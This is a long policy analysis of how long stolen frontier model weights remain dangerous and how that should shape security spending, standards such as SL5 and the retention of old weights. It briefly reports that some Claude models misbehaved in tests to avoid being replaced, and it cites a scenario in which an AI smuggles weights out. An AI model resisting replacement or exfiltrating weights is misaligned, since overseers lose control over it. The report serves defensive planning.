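Finding the intruder after 17 days doesn't save the first model, because the developer can't get the file back. The developer can save that model only by interrupting the transfer, which might last hours or months depending on how much data can leave unnoticed. But closing the intruder's access before month 4 protects every later model. A developer that is bad at keeping intruders out can still prevent most of the harm in this example by finding them quickly.

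Li allegedly took a single copy shortly before leaving, and a routine check of the logs revealed it in less than three weeks. Ding kept uploading for about a year and stayed in his job for months afterwards, so his case is closer to standing access. A skilled state intruder should be harder to find than either. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years, so the case in the bottom row of the table is plausible.

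Discovering a theft can also reduce the harm from models the intruder already has. If a developer knows that someone has stolen a model good at hacking, it can use its own copy to look for the software flaws the stolen one would find, and warn the companies affected. If nobody notices the theft, that work may not start until the first attacks, or until an equally capable open-weight model makes the danger obvious.

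## How much secrecy each kind of harm calls for

The value of keeping a model secret depends on what defenders can do before attackers have an equally good one. A few months is long enough to fix many of the flaws in a web browser but far too short to prepare a country for an engineered pandemic.

Bernardi and colleagues sort possible responses to AI misuse by where they interrupt the harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, defence stops an attempt from succeeding, and remedies limit the damage if it succeeds. These responses can take anywhere from weeks to decades.

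### Cyberattacks: finding and fixing the flaws

The main defence against hacking is to find software flaws, write fixes and install them before attackers find the same flaws. Of these steps, AI has sped up finding flaws the most. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla attributes this to better models and to better techniques for steering them and filtering out false alarms. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included over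 five times as many patches as usual.

Many open-source projects have struggled to keep up with fixing the flaws reported to them. By May 22, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By early November, Anthropic's public list had grown to 37,966 findings, with only 217 shown as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts nearly 12,000 new findings and 15 new fixes since September. Some findings also waste people's time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

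Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) argues that VulnCheck misreads Anthropic's figures in part of its criticism. The list also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. Mozilla alone fixed more bugs in April than the 217 marked as fixed on the whole list, so the total number of fixes must be far higher. Still, a company with paid security engineers can evidently do much more with a head start than a few volunteers can.

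### Getting the fixes installed

A fix protects only the machines that have it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, and had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which draws on over a billion records at the security company Qualys, reports that 35% of affected cases were still open four weeks after a flaw was added to the list, and that about 9% looked likely to stay open indefinitely. Qualys sells software that automates patching, but its data also show that organisations closed more cases than ever, although the number of cases grew faster, almost eightfold in four years.

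Administrators may delay installing a patch because they often have to test it first in case it crashes something, and because many patches require taking a system offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). They can patch much faster when the software updates itself or the danger is obvious. The company behind the web-hosting software cPanel had a fix ready about 28 hours after confirming a report of a serious flaw, and over 98% of servers later had an updated version, according to cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026).

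### When the fix itself helps the attacker

Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Turning a fix into a working attack used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working attacks from 8 of them. It also gained full control of Windows machines using 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the core's source code. SecurityWeek reports that the model finished all eight Windows attacks within 18 hours, while a Windows patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the devices a company manages.

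Epoch's Firefox test showed that turning a public security fix into a working exploit no longer requires a closed model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Firefox and Chrome both ship updates weekly, which still leaves attackers enough time.

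The $1,000 cost of each attack excludes the more than $100,000 that the researchers first spent on preparation and early tests. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on October 27. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about another $100,000. Such attacks are not yet possible for every amateur or against every browser, but an organised criminal group could easily afford them, and no provider's safeguards hindered the researchers.

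Real attackers are fast too. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers began using a flaw in WordPress, the popular website software, about 90 minutes after its developers released the fix on July 17.

This gives defenders another reason to value secrecy. While only they have a model as good as Mythos Preview, they can publish fixes with less risk that someone will quickly turn them into attacks. Most attackers lacked such a model until Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, so publishing a fix was safer in May than it would have been in September.

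### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language that runs some 70% of websites, contained two dangerous flaws for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that researchers found several bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the bugs went unfixed. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif built working attacks with some help from AI. A bug that researchers judged harmless can become exploitable when a better model appears.

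The PHP Foundation released emergency fixes on October 21. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempted attacks came on October 17 and that mass activity began shortly after the fixes. According to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026), the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by October 22, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Japanese banks had gone offline anyway. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later reported some successful exploitation but no wave of attacks.

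Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Perhaps it did, but it was partly luck that the flaws turned out to be awkward to exploit. Patching also has a limit, since PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. A few more months would have helped a website that still runs one of these versions only if its owner had used the time to upgrade.

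### Are four to seven months enough?

Suppose defenders get a new model on the day of its release and find flaws at a steady rate until attackers have an equally good one. Call this period L, and let F be the time from finding a flaw to installing the fix. At the end of the period, the share of those flaws that defenders have closed is

1 − F/L

The median organisation takes about 1.4 months to install a fix. Allowing another month to write and release the fix makes F about 2.4 months. The table uses AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for the lag in hacking.

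| Time from finding a flaw to installing the fix | Share closed with a 4-month lag | Share closed with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month (software that updates itself) | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 months (typical organisation) | 40% | 66% |
| 6 months (short-staffed project or old equipment) | 0% | 14% |

If a thief had a usable copy two months after release, a typical organisation would not yet have installed any fixes. Halving F would help as much as doubling the lag, so faster patching is a good alternative to longer secrecy.

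The lag is therefore long enough for browsers and phones, about half as long as an ordinary company needs, and much too short for power grids and water systems. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes that Anthropic itself says securing critical infrastructure may take years. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) adds that the best models may become too expensive for defenders to use everywhere, because defenders have to check all of their software while an attacker can use the same computation on one part of it.

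For such systems, remedies may be a better use of the time. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. These work even against flaws nobody has found, and preparing them doesn't require a frontier model.

### Biological weapons

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a form of avoidance. Before making a sequence, a company checks whether it resembles part of a known dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The software existed long before governments required anyone to use it. The US health department published voluntary guidance for DNA companies in 2010, but even a partial requirement took another fourteen years. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, and in May 2025 a new administration ordered a rewrite of those rules.

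Defences against an engineered pathogen include protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and earlier detection. Routine tests check for pathogens already on a list, so an engineered one might go unnoticed until doctors saw unusual cases. Broad, continuous sequencing of sewage could reveal it earlier, but would presumably take years to set up in enough places.

Vaccines are mainly a remedy, because nobody can test one against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, about 11 months later. Designing the vaccine took days, and testing and manufacturing took most of the rest. Several governments have since adopted a target of 100 days. Extra months of secrecy would help with vaccines only if governments used them to build factories and prepare trials.

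Bernardi and colleagues give general reasons why adaptation is slow. People first have to understand the danger, institutions need money and staff, and countries have to coordinate. Measures against smoking took decades even after the harm was widely understood. AI can speed up some laboratory work, but it can't do much to speed up a government's decision to act.

Against a patient attacker, secrecy helps only if a defence arrives during the delay. If a defence is equally likely to arrive in any month and takes three years on average, the chance that it arrives during a nine-month delay is about 22%. If it takes ten years on average, the chance is 7%.

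The timing can matter more than these averages suggest. A country that will finish its screening system in six months gains a great deal from a nine-month delay, while one that will finish in five years gains almost nothing from the same delay on one model. (It gains more if every developer protects every model, because terrorists are then always nine months behind where they would otherwise be.)

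Even a short delay reduces the risk from impatient attackers. If a group with the model would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a nine-month delay reduces the total risk by about 1.5 percentage points. That reduction is very valuable when the catastrophe could kill millions of people.

A stolen model would probably help a state weapons programme less than it would help a small group, because the state already has skilled biologists and laboratories. A small group's wait for a substitute is harder to estimate than in hacking, because testers have studied biology less closely. The 8-to-10-month lag on private tests seems a sensible starting point, since tuning for famous benchmarks affects it less. The lag could be longer if open-weight developers keep dangerous biology out of their training data.

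### A lead in AI research

A thief who speeds up his own AI research with a stolen model keeps that progress even after others catch up with the model. Suppose a rival laboratory works m₀ times as fast with its own models as it would with no AI, and m₁ times as fast with the stolen one. If it has the stolen model for T months before it would have had an equally good one, its lasting gain is

(m₁ − m₀) × T

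measured in months of research without AI. With m₁ = 2, m₀ = 1.5 and T = 9, the gain is 4.5 months. If the stolen model made research ten times faster and the laboratory's own models only doubled its pace, the same nine months would be worth 72 months of unaided research, or six years. Large speed-ups also increase the value of a lead measured on the calendar, since a leader working ten times as fast gets nearly a year of ordinary progress done every five weeks.

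*The Closing Window* warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by running, without large training runs. This is most plausible for new algorithms that researchers can test with little compute.

A developer also can't be sure how long its lead is. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* repeats a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in building a model as powerful as Mythos. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was also a big jump in hacking ability, came out the same month.

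#### How much does AI speed up AI research today?

The speed-up from the best internal models is uncertain, and researchers' impressions are a poor guide to it. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Models have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is obsolete, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason not to rely on surveys.

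Security work gives a more recent example of what to expect. Mozilla had been fixing about 30 security bugs a month and then fixed 423 in one month, a 14-fold increase. Many open-source projects had a flood of reports and hardly any more fixes, because checking and repairing still depended on a few people. If AI made half of a laboratory's work 14 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only about 1.9 times as fast:

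1 / (0.5 + 0.5/14) ≈ 1.9

AI research has similar bottlenecks, particularly the chips and time that experiments need. To speed up the whole process tenfold, AI would have to do nearly all of it or make nearly all of it faster. AI could therefore speed up single tasks enormously but research overall much less, though that could change quickly once AI removes the last few bottlenecks.

#### The two-year standard

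Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has proposed that when a company's AI makes its research ten times faster, an attempt to steal the model's weights should have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. This should hold even if the theft is among China's three highest-priority cyber operations of the year, a standard that corresponds roughly to SL5. He would want the same protection for algorithmic secrets soon afterwards, and also against people secretly using the model on the company's own computers. He says slightly weaker security might be enough if AI multiplies only research labour by ten and other bottlenecks keep the overall speedup smaller.

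Greenblatt's two-year standard makes sense even for a model that others will match in nine months, because a state that spends two years breaking into a company would take whatever model is newest when it succeeds. The company therefore has to keep its defences up continuously. If the risk is constant, the standard allows a 5 to 11% chance of theft per year, or 4 to 8% over nine months.

One critic, who has worked in formal security, thinks no company will meet this standard. He argues that RAND's measures leave out many ordinary spying techniques and that no measures could protect a file in daily use against such an effort. He expects companies to reject the strict isolation and supply-chain rules, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. He would rather they prepare for the consequences of theft but doubts they will, since they would first have to admit that their defences will probably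 fail.

The critic is probably right about the next year or two, since outsiders estimate that companies are at around SL3. But a standard can be useful even when nobody meets it. If a company can't protect a model that would make a rival's research ten times faster, that is a reason to delay training the model or to keep fewer copies of it. A defence with a 50% chance of lasting nine months would also be much better than none.

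### Commercial loss

A developer loses money from a theft only while customers would pay more for the stolen model than for the alternatives. That period can end before any open-weight model catches up, because the developer replaces its own models quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about three months after Fable 5, so its most demanding customers could switch to the newer model well before Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Fable 5.

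Older models can stay on sale for longer because some customers don't want to retest their software with a new one. Z.ai was still using Claude Opus 4.6 heavily months after its release. But once an equally good open-weight model exists, these customers are paying for reliability, support and convenience, which a thief can't get by copying the weights.

A respectable competitor would also find it hard to sell a stolen model openly, since a watermark or a lawsuit could expose the theft. It would gain more by studying the stolen model or using it to train its own. Criminals have less reason to worry about exposure. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects access to open-weight models to be sold on an underground market, as malware and stolen passwords are now. The same sellers could offer a stolen closed model at a higher price until an open-weight model matched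 it.

### The horizons compared

The horizons below are this report's own rough estimates, counted from the end of training. Except in the AI research row, they assume the developer keeps the model private for four months before release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. They don't cover models that have memorised confidential data.

| Harm | Thief | Inputs | Own estimate of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
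| Cyberattack | Criminal group | 4 months private, then a lag of 4 to 7 months | 8–11 months |
| Biological attack | Small group | 4 months private, then a lag of 8 to 10 months | 12–14 months |
| Loss of economic or military lead | Rival state laboratory | Matches the model after 9 months; harm shrinks with the remaining lead | 7 months |
| Faster AI research | Rival state laboratory | Unreleased model; a tenth to a third of the leader's computation, which falls 3- to 10-fold a year | 6–25 months |
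| Commercial loss | Competitor | 4 months private, then 3 months to the developer's next model or 5 to an open-weight match | 7–9 months |

For a lost lead, the figure is seven months, the age at which a theft would add only 5% as much harm as a theft on day one. The range is widest for AI research, because nobody can distil an unreleased model and the rival has to train its own. An error in this row would also matter most.

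The inputs could easily change, so the next table shows the effect of three separate changes, with the four months before release kept fixed. In the last column, competitors catch up three times as fast and the developer replaces its own models three times as often.

| Harm | Now | Lag doubles | Open releases stop | Progress triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, criminal group | 8–11 months | 12–18 | 24–50 | 5–6 |
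| Biological attack, small group | 12–14 months | 20–24 | 24–50 | 7 |
| Lost lead, state laboratory | 7 months | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Faster AI research, state laboratory | 6–25 months | 11–50 | 6–25 | 2–8 |
| Commercial loss, competitor | 7–9 months | 7–14 | 7–10 | 5–6 |

If developers stopped releasing models openly, a state laboratory would hardly be affected, but the horizon for criminals and terrorists would lengthen to between two and four years. A group with a hundredth of the computation used to train the original model would have to wait that long before it could train its own. Most such groups would never train one, so for them the horizon might last until defences made the capability harmless.

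Faster progress shortens the time that weights need to stay secret for every kind of harm, but it doesn't make theft less dangerous. If the lag in hacking fell to between 1.3 and 2.3 months, a typical organisation that needs 2.4 months to find and install a fix would close none of the new flaws in time. Defenders would therefore need the developer to guard each model for the whole of that shorter period.

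### Worthless or decisive?

A sceptic could accept all these estimates and still think a few months of secrecy are worthless, because defences against pandemics take years, old PHP servers will never be patched, and an intruder with lasting access will take the next model anyway. Secrecy might even do harm. Saxe argues that once attackers could download GLM-5.2, keeping Mythos from most defenders left those defenders worse equipped.

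Saxe's objection is a good argument against restricting who may use a model, but a much weaker one against guarding the weights, because a developer can let thousands of defenders use a model through its service while keeping the weights secret. The rest of the sceptic's case is strongest in biology.

Mozilla fixed more than a year's worth of Firefox bugs in one month, which supports the view that months are decisive. AI research supports that view better because the thief's gains last. If a rival whose own models gave it no speed-up used a stolen model for nine months, and its research went 20% faster, it would gain less than two months. If the stolen model tripled its pace, it would gain 18 months. That would put a laboratory that had been a year behind in the lead, provided that the developer it robbed hadn't sped up as well.

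## What the horizon means for security spending

A security measure is worth buying if it prevents more harm than it costs. The harm from stolen model weights depends on how old the model is when a thief gets them, so a measure that protects the weights for five years may provide most of its benefit in the first year.

### Valuing a control

Suppose a control lowers the chance that someone steals a model in month t of its life by Δp(t). A theft at that age would add risk R(t). The control is then worth

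V = Σ Δp(t) × R(t), summed over every month of every model it protects

A developer should buy the control if V exceeds its cost, including the cost of slower research. When two controls would stop the same thief, the second adds value only by stopping thefts that the first would miss.

In an invented example, a theft on day one would add $10 billion of expected harm. Thieves have a 1% chance of succeeding each month, and a security control halves that chance. If substitutes arrive at a constant rate with a mean wait of six months, the control's value in the first year is 0.5% × $10 billion × 6 × (1 − e⁻²), or about $259 million. The table compares this with the control's value over the next four years and with the results for two other mean waits.

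| How long others take to match the model | Value of the control in year one | Value in years two to five |
|---|---|---|
| Always 9 months | $225 million | Nothing |
| 6 months on average, at a constant rate | $259 million | $41 million |
| 24 months on average, at a constant rate | $472 million | $629 million |

The nine months in the first row allow four before release and five after. The five months are close to the 4.4-month lag that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured from the length of the tasks models can complete.

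If the control costs $50 million a year, a developer facing the six-month average should pay for one year and then stop. The next four years would cost $200 million and prevent $41 million of harm. With the 24-month average, it should pay for all five years. A developer can't know in advance which case it is in, so it should budget for the first year and decide on the rest once it can see which models have become available. (These sums ignore the chance that somebody has already stolen the model, which would reduce the later figures most.)

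### The 37% rule

In 2002, the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Their paper, *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considers two broad families of formulas linking spending to the chance of a breach. For both, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing.

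A simple case shows where the number comes from. Suppose the expected loss is E dollars, and spending z dollars reduces it to E × e^(−kz), where k measures how well security works. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss, which gives

z = ln(kE) / k

As a share of the expected loss, the optimal spending is ln(x)/x, where x = kE. This share peaks at 1/e, when x = e. The firm should spend less if security is less effective than that, because further spending stops being worthwhile sooner, and also if it is more effective, because a smaller sum is enough.

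In the six-month example, the expected loss is 1% × $10 billion × 6, or $600 million per model, so the ceiling is about $221 million. But other people may bear most of that loss. If the developer would bear only $1 billion of the $10 billion, its own expected loss is $60 million, and it would spend at most $22 million if it counted only its own losses.

Gordon and Loeb also assumed a firm that cares only about its average loss, and they excluded catastrophes. Most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of a pandemic. In Gordon and Loeb's formulas, the first dollars help most, which is often untrue against a determined thief. If a building has five ways in, locking four of them may achieve very little. Suppose $400 million of security prevented nothing, but $500 million prevented the whole expected loss of $600 million. It would then be right to spend the $500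 million, which is 83% of that loss.

The 37% figure is a useful check on a company buying many small security improvements to protect its own profits, but it isn't a sensible limit on what a society should spend to keep a dangerous model from being stolen.

### Slow buildings for short-lived secrets

Security measures that take three years to build can be worth starting even if a model's weights need to stay secret for only nine months. They will be finished too late to protect the model that prompted them, but they can protect every model that comes afterwards.

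The available cost estimates are rough. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has published Nevo's plan for a national effort to reach SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states. The plan, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, puts the cost of full-scale facilities at tens of billions of dollars. Suppose a facility costs $30 billion and protects three new models a year for ten years. That is $1 billion per model, excluding running costs. If a theft soon after training would add $10 billion of harm, the facility has to lower each model's chance of such a theft by ten percentage points to pay for itself. If the theft would add $100 billion of harm, which seems possible for a model that can automate AI research, the facility only has to lower that chance by one percentage point.

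$30 billion is also small compared with what companies already spend on data centres. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that American operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start. A company that waits until it needs SL5 may have to rebuild its data centres.

#### What the SL5 draft asks for

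The standard that Thiergart and colleagues are writing is still at version 0.1, dated March 2026, and covers only the measures that have to start years in advance. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that run only approved and signed code. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility. The wider network around it, where researchers work and AI systems run experiments, has no connection to the internet. Special hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted drives. The rooms follow the construction rules for American intelligence facilities, with shielding against radio leaks and no wireless devices, and nobody may be alone inside.

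The chips may take longest, because they need to stop the computer they are attached to from reading their memory, and the manufacturer has to design this protection in before production. Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because their protection depends on the main processor and Nvidia doesn't claim that it withstands physical attacks. An AI developer can't fix that after delivery by spending more.

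The draft's ban on direct network links between enclaves could make research much more expensive, because developers increasingly want to train a model across several sites. The task force hasn't settled whether long-distance links can ever be secure enough against a state. If they can't, companies might have to train each model at one site or carry updates between sites on drives. The draft mentions daily deliveries, but only as a speculative example.

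A network with no outside connections also can't serve customers. The draft is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best models are worth more inside the company than on sale. Those models also have the longest and least certain horizons, so the expensive protection suits them quite well.

#### Building first, deciding later

The task force wants companies to be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to, rather than have every company adopt all this now. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the time as three to six months.

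SL5 takes six months to put in place, and the weights of a model good at hacking matter for eight to eleven. If a company decided on SL5 the day it finished training such a model, only two to five months of the horizon would be left when the security was ready. The company therefore has to decide before training ends, and preferably before training starts.

Nevo's plan partly addresses the risk that a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Before building full-size facilities, the government would fund small ones that can run a model but not train it. Engineers would use them to test the designs, and they could also house a finished model in an emergency. He would have the White House coordinate the work over two to three years, while the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA test the companies' systems by attacking them every quarter. The government would own the large facilities and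 run them with private partners, much as it runs its national laboratories.

Work on less demanding standards is also under way. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for AI data centres. Outsiders estimate that the leading companies are at roughly SL3, so a precise standard for that level might reduce more risk in the next two years than one for SL5.

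### Which controls to buy first

Insider controls and fast detection have the strongest claim to additional security spending. The two best-documented cases at AI companies both involved employees, and finding an intruder before the next model is finished protects every later model. The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted of five staff tiers. It would repeat background checks every 13 months for that tier and every 18 months for the lowest. Both intervals are longer than the useful life of most models, so the checks protect a company's series of models, but only continuous monitoring is likely to protect a particular one. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private companies can't vet people as deeply as governments can, which makes the two-person rule more important.

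The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary offices may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre. Operators may also hesitate to shut down a suspicious machine because idle computing time is expensive.

A hard limit on outbound data comes second because it works even when nobody notices the thief. The limit can be set from the horizon, so that stealing the weights over the network takes longer than they stay valuable. Moving a 1.56-terabyte file over 262 days requires an average of 0.55 megabits a second. If the thief can shrink the file by a factor of 3.5, the limit has to be about 0.16 megabits a second.

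That would still let out around 4,400 tokens of plain text a second, which is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers but far too little for a popular product. If each exchange had 10,000 tokens of output, Alibaba's accounts alone drew about 185,000 tokens a second from Claude. A limit this strict is practical only for models that few people use. For other models, Brundage suggests a more flexible limit that lets through only approved kinds of queries and responses, up to a certain volume each day, and triggers a review for anything else. The SL5 draft recommends removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, which saves bandwidth and withholds the text that is most useful for distillation.

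Companies should apply both of these controls to unreleased models before released ones. For a harm that depends only on having the model, about 69% of the value of protecting it falls in the four months before release, assuming a fixed wait of nine months and a constant chance of theft. Extra care in those months needn't be expensive. According to ASIS International, the measures in the EU's code of practice include a register of every device that holds the weights and a ban on copying them to devices the company doesn't manage. Researchers lose some convenience by working on a managed server for four months, but the company doesn't have to build anything.

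Defences against distillation come next, and the evidence that they work is mixed. Brundage thinks it is hard to stop distillation without making the product less useful, and Alibaba quickly replaced its banned accounts. But Z.ai gave up on copying hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 when the model's safeguards got in the way. The money is probably better spent on guarding a few dangerous abilities than on trying to stop all copying. Stopping distillation would also make the weights more worth protecting, since a model that rivals can't copy through its outputs stays ahead for longer.

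Special protection for algorithmic insights is harder to rank, because insights may outlast any one model. Good insider controls already provide some of this protection, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the top two levels of protection could restrict employees' travel and communication, and might take years of preparation and government support. Brundage doubts that companies can afford to protect most of their insights. A company could reasonably apply the lower levels everywhere and reserve the upper ones for the few methods that would help a rival most.

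Post-quantum encryption is the lowest spending priority for ordinary weights, because most recordings of encrypted transfers will be worthless by the time a quantum computer can decrypt them. But if a rival can already break the encryption that protects weights in transit, which the December discoveries make more plausible, better encryption becomes one of the highest priorities.

### What to do with old weights

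A developer can delete an obsolete model's weights, protect them less carefully, publish them or store them indefinitely. Most obsolete models pose so little added risk that the developer can choose among these options for other reasons.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. From the date of the promise, this also covers models it uses heavily internally. Anthropic's reasons include that some users prefer particular old models and that researchers can still learn from them. In tests, some Claude models also misbehaved to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hopes that preservation will make replacement less threatening to them. Its last and most speculative reason is that models might have interests of their own. In January 2026, Claude Opus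 3 became the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Developers can keep a model's weights forever without always guarding them at full strength. A retired model is easier to protect than one customers are using, because its weights no longer have to be on thousands of chips around the world. An encrypted copy on a disconnected drive costs very little, and two people can hold separate parts of the key.

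The promise is harder to defend for an unusually dangerous model. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines an AI that Anthropic has to shut down in a hurry. If the danger is severe enough, he argues, keeping the weights may be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or another AI might smuggle them out. He concludes that Anthropic shouldn't have made the commitment. A commenter suggests storing such weights offline in isolation, as laboratories store smallpox.

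The spending rule partly supports both of them. If an offline copy has a 0.1% chance of theft each year and the theft would add $100 billion of harm, the expected harm from storing it is $100 million a year. Research on the old weights would probably not be worth that much every year. Once the public has an equally capable model, or defences have made the capability harmless, keeping the same copy adds almost no expected harm. Haggstrom is right that an unconditional promise is a mistake, but offline storage is good enough for nearly all the models the promise covers.

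Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights also lasts only as long as the company does. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz suggests arranging for someone else to take over any weights that aren't yet safe to release. That seems wise, since a bankrupt company is unlikely to maintain good security.

#### Publishing them

xAI has taken another route with some of its older models. It released the weights of Grok 1 in 2024. In August 2025 it published its best model of the previous year, under a licence that forbids using it to train other large models, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports. Elon Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, and TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) records that he repeated the promise in February. About a year after he first made it, *Community questions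 Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* described users complaining that the model still wasn't out. That page summarises a Reddit discussion, so it is weak evidence, but it does show that a promise to publish isn't a reliable date for a substitute.

Publishing an old model's weights adds little risk once a better model is available for download, and it gives researchers something to study. Because publication can't be undone, a developer should first check that downloadable models match the old one on each dangerous ability, not just on average, and that the weights don't contain confidential text. If the developer built its current model on the old one, an attacker could also use the old weights to look for ways around the current model's safeguards. The same checks make sense before a developer moves weights to less secure machines, although that decision is at least partly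 reversible.

### The European end date

The EU's code of practice for AI includes a version of the confidentiality horizon. The code is voluntary and offers developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models commit to protecting them from theft until they publish or securely delete the weights. But the commitment doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

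This is a sensible principle, but the wording leaves it unclear whether a model is exempt when a downloadable one is better at some things and worse at others. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on a general index. If that is enough, Fable 5 became exempt in November 2026. If the downloadable model has to be better at everything, including the unusual tasks on which open-weight models tend to lag, Fable 5 may stay covered for a good while longer.

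The code's introduction supports the stricter reading because it says to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks. A company would defeat that purpose if it stopped guarding a model because of its average score while the model could still write exploits that no public model could.

The exemption has two other gaps. It compares only capabilities, so it could cover a model that has memorised medical records or trade secrets (other laws may still protect those). It also requires the old model to be "inferior", so a strict reader could say that an equally good public model isn't enough. For dangerous capabilities, a clearer rule would end the duty once downloadable models match the old one on every serious risk the developer has identified, and an independent tester agrees.

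A company could put the same condition in its own safety framework. This would be better than a fixed date, which might come before anyone has matched the model or only after everyone has. The condition would also give the security team a reason to keep measuring the lag.

### How much will companies give up for security?

Miles Brundage and Jeffrey Ladish seem to disagree about whether any of this will happen. Brundage wrote *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* against the idea that protecting AI from states is hopeless or not worth the trouble. Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic and now runs the research group Palisade, gave a February 2024 talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

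Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. A company that spent that much while its rivals didn't would fall behind, so he expected market pressure to get companies to SL3, or SL4 in a few cases, and no further. He also pointed out that spending alone isn't enough. The United States put more than $50 billion into the intellectual property of the F-35 fighter, and China still obtained many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure contractors first.

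But he called weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, because it needs hard engineering and money more than new science. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by the time of his talk.

Brundage agrees that security is expensive, but he is less concerned about the expense of guards and equipment than about slowing everybody down. Research suffers if fewer employees can use a model or if they can't discuss their ideas with other teams. He thinks a measure that slowed a company by half would be untenable, and that requiring security clearances for everyone wouldn't work because so many important researchers aren't American citizens.

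The horizon allows a rough test of that trade. A measure that slows research by 10% sets the developer back about 1.2 months a year. If a theft would move a rival forward by nine months, the measure has to lower the yearly chance of theft by about 13 percentage points just to preserve the developer's lead. If the theft would move the rival forward by 18 months, about seven points is enough. A 50% slowdown would have to lower the chance by 67 points in the nine-month case, which supports Brundage's view that no company would accept it. The test overstates the benefit of security in that a stolen lead fades, while lost research time doesn't come back. It also understates the benefit by leaving out what criminals or terrorists might do with the model.

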